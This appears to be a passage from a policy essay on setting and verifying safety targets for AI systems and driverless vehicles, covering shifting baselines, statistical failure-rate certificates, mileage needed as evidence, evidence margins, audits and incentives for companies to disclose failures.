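Ziosi and colleagues warn that a baseline that keeps shifting can hide a steady rise in risk, much as the frog in the fable fails to notice that its water is heating up. If a company permits each model to be 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth successor will be

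1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times as risky as the original, although no single step looked alarming. Comparing models with competitors' can make this worse, because each company's release gives the others a reason to relax.

On the roads, a fixed baseline causes the opposite problem. Britain aims to cut deaths and serious injuries by 65% from their 2022–2024 level by 2035. If it succeeds and traffic stays the same, a driverless fleet that only matched the old rate would cause almost three times as much harm per mile as the average vehicle in 2035. A regulator could avoid both problems by naming the baseline year in the target and requiring a public decision to change the year.

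### A published failure rate with a certificate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose an approach to AI similar to aviation's. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. The developer then runs statistical tests that need no access to the system's inner workings. The system passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than δ.

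The main attraction of this approach is that it makes the value judgement openly, separate from the technical one. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents society will accept in exchange for faster travel. Citizens could dispute δ before a system went into use, and anyone with suitable access could repeat the test.

The proposed tests are much less convincing than the division of labour. They add random disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise, to sample images and measure how strongly the network's output favours a wrong answer. They then fit a normal distribution to these scores to estimate how often the network would fail. In one check on a language model, the estimates differed from exact counts by up to 0.17 percentage points. That is impressive for a rate of about 5%, but the error is 1.7 million times the one-in-a-billion limit in Levy and Perl's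 example of an automatic emergency brake. Levy and Perl report no measured failure rate for a real braking system.

The statistical bound they recommend also becomes unworkable at such small rates. To bring its margin of error down to one in a billion with 99% confidence, a developer would need about

ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

sample images. At a million images a second, this would take about 73,000 years. A simpler test that permits no failures would need 4.6 billion images, or less than an hour and a half at the same speed. But the images would have to be independent samples of real driving, and a billion disturbed copies of familiar street scenes would not reveal how the brake responds to something new.

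Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that their certificate covers neither unfamiliar conditions nor explainability. They also cite, in support of their case, a 2011 source for the claim that no commercial aircraft had crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. In the later Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software followed its specification, but the specification was wrong, and testing the software against it would not have revealed the error.

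*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) raises the deeper objection that measuring random failures is not feasible for software and does not help engineers find the mistake behind a failure. Hardware wears out at random, so engineers can measure how often a part breaks. Software doesn't wear out but fails because of a mistake in its design, and it will fail whenever conditions trigger that mistake.

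The second half of this argument is right, but the first half goes too far for vehicles. A bus that always fails to react to people with open umbrellas at dusk still has a failure rate, because pedestrians with umbrellas turn up at irregular intervals. But that rate depends on the climate and route as much as on the bus, and could be far higher in a rainier city. Khlaaf's own proposal, to define the conditions in which a system is meant to work and assess its hazards there, would also make a failure rate more meaningful.

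### How much evidence a stricter target needs

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to prove themselves on the road. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Using the bound of 3.0/*n* for a record without failures, a fleet would need

3.0 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

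without a death for a regulator to be 95% confident that it was at least as safe as human drivers. To show that it was five times as safe, it would need five times the distance, or almost 1.4 billion miles. The distances given earlier for Waymo were shorter because the human rate of fatal crashes where its cars drive is about twice this national death rate.

A fleet exactly five times as safe as people would meet the target but probably fail the test, because it would average three deaths in 1.4 billion miles and have only a 5% chance of having none. A fleet would have to be about 67 times as safe as people to have an 80% chance of passing. A regulator can make the test fairer by lengthening it and permitting some deaths, but a fleet ten times as safe as people would then need to drive about 9 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is at least five times as safe.

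If 4,500 robotaxis each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would need a little over a year to cover 275 million miles, six years for 1.4 billion and 40 years for 9 billion. Their software would change many times in that period, so a regulator might not count every mile in full.

Regulators can learn much sooner from harms that are more common than deaths, such as injuries. Fifty million miles were enough to estimate that Waymo's cars caused about a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers, though with wide uncertainty. Regulators could therefore set a strict target for injuries at first and add a limit on deaths when there is enough evidence. This relies on injuries and deaths falling together, but a new kind of failure, such as dragging a person who is under the car, might cause few injuries and an unusually large share of deaths.

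### Four ways to respond

A regulator can do more to account for public aversion than change the numerical target. The table compares four options. No study has tested them against one another, so the comparison is inferred from the surveys, experiments and cases.

| Lever | Part of the aversion it answers | What it may worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter rate | Wish for less harm, and fear of disasters if the limit tightens with size | Deaths while people wait for the machine; the temptation to hide failures |
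| Evidence margin | Doubt about a new machine or an unexplained failure | Barriers to small companies; reluctance to update software |
| Duty to investigate and explain | Anxiety that nobody knows the cause or will prevent a repeat | Plausible stories in place of real causes |
| Terms that reward disclosure | Suspicion that the company is hiding something | The impression that a company can buy forgiveness |

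A stricter limit on the failure rate is appropriate for harms that people would still mind after seeing good evidence and getting used to the machine. It does not make failures easier to understand. It also makes each reported failure more damaging to the company, because a company close to the limit could lose its permit over one more crash.

An evidence margin leaves the target unchanged but requires the upper bound on the harm, not the best estimate, to fall below it. The margin shrinks as the fleet builds up a record. After one death, the upper bound is 4.7 times the observed rate; after ten deaths it is 1.7 times, and after a hundred 1.2 times. By coincidence, the multiplier after one death is about the same as the extra safety that people in the surveys wanted. If their demand mostly reflects doubt, a margin suits it better than a permanent factor, which would stay in force long after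 the doubt had gone. Raman and colleagues recommend margins for frontier AI for the same reason, but nobody can calculate one this way for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, because there is no record to use.

A margin helps only if companies are honest about the evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for independent audits of AI companies. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two. A regulator could require a wider margin when auditors have seen less of the evidence.

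The duty to investigate is the only measure aimed directly at inexplicable failures. A company that would lose its permit for admitting it didn't know the cause would have a strong incentive to invent one. A regulator should therefore ask for explanations that make testable predictions, and let a company that can't find the cause drive more miles instead. A duty to explain every decision in advance would be harder to defend, because most people value accuracy over explanation when the stakes are high.

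Rewarding disclosure can reduce the harm that the other measures cause. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established good practice. Companies that disclose could receive credit for miles already driven.

Suppose the invented bus company has driven 6 million of the miles it needs, at a cost of $5 a mile, when one of its buses seriously injures somebody for no known reason. With one failure on its record, it must drive 3.5 million more miles, which will cost $17.5 million. If it hides the failure and the regulator finds out, it also loses credit for the first 6 million and has to spend $47.5 million driving all 9.5 million again. Hiding then pays only if the chance of discovery is below

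17.5 ÷ 47.5 ≈ 37%.

This penalty grows with the record the company stands to lose, unlike a fine with a fixed limit. But it would barely deter a company that has just started testing and has few miles to lose, so new fleets would still need inspections and protection for employees who report failures. The arrangement also does nothing for the injured person, who may see a company keep its permit because it filed the right report. She would still need compensation that does not depend on whether anyone finds out why the bus hit her.
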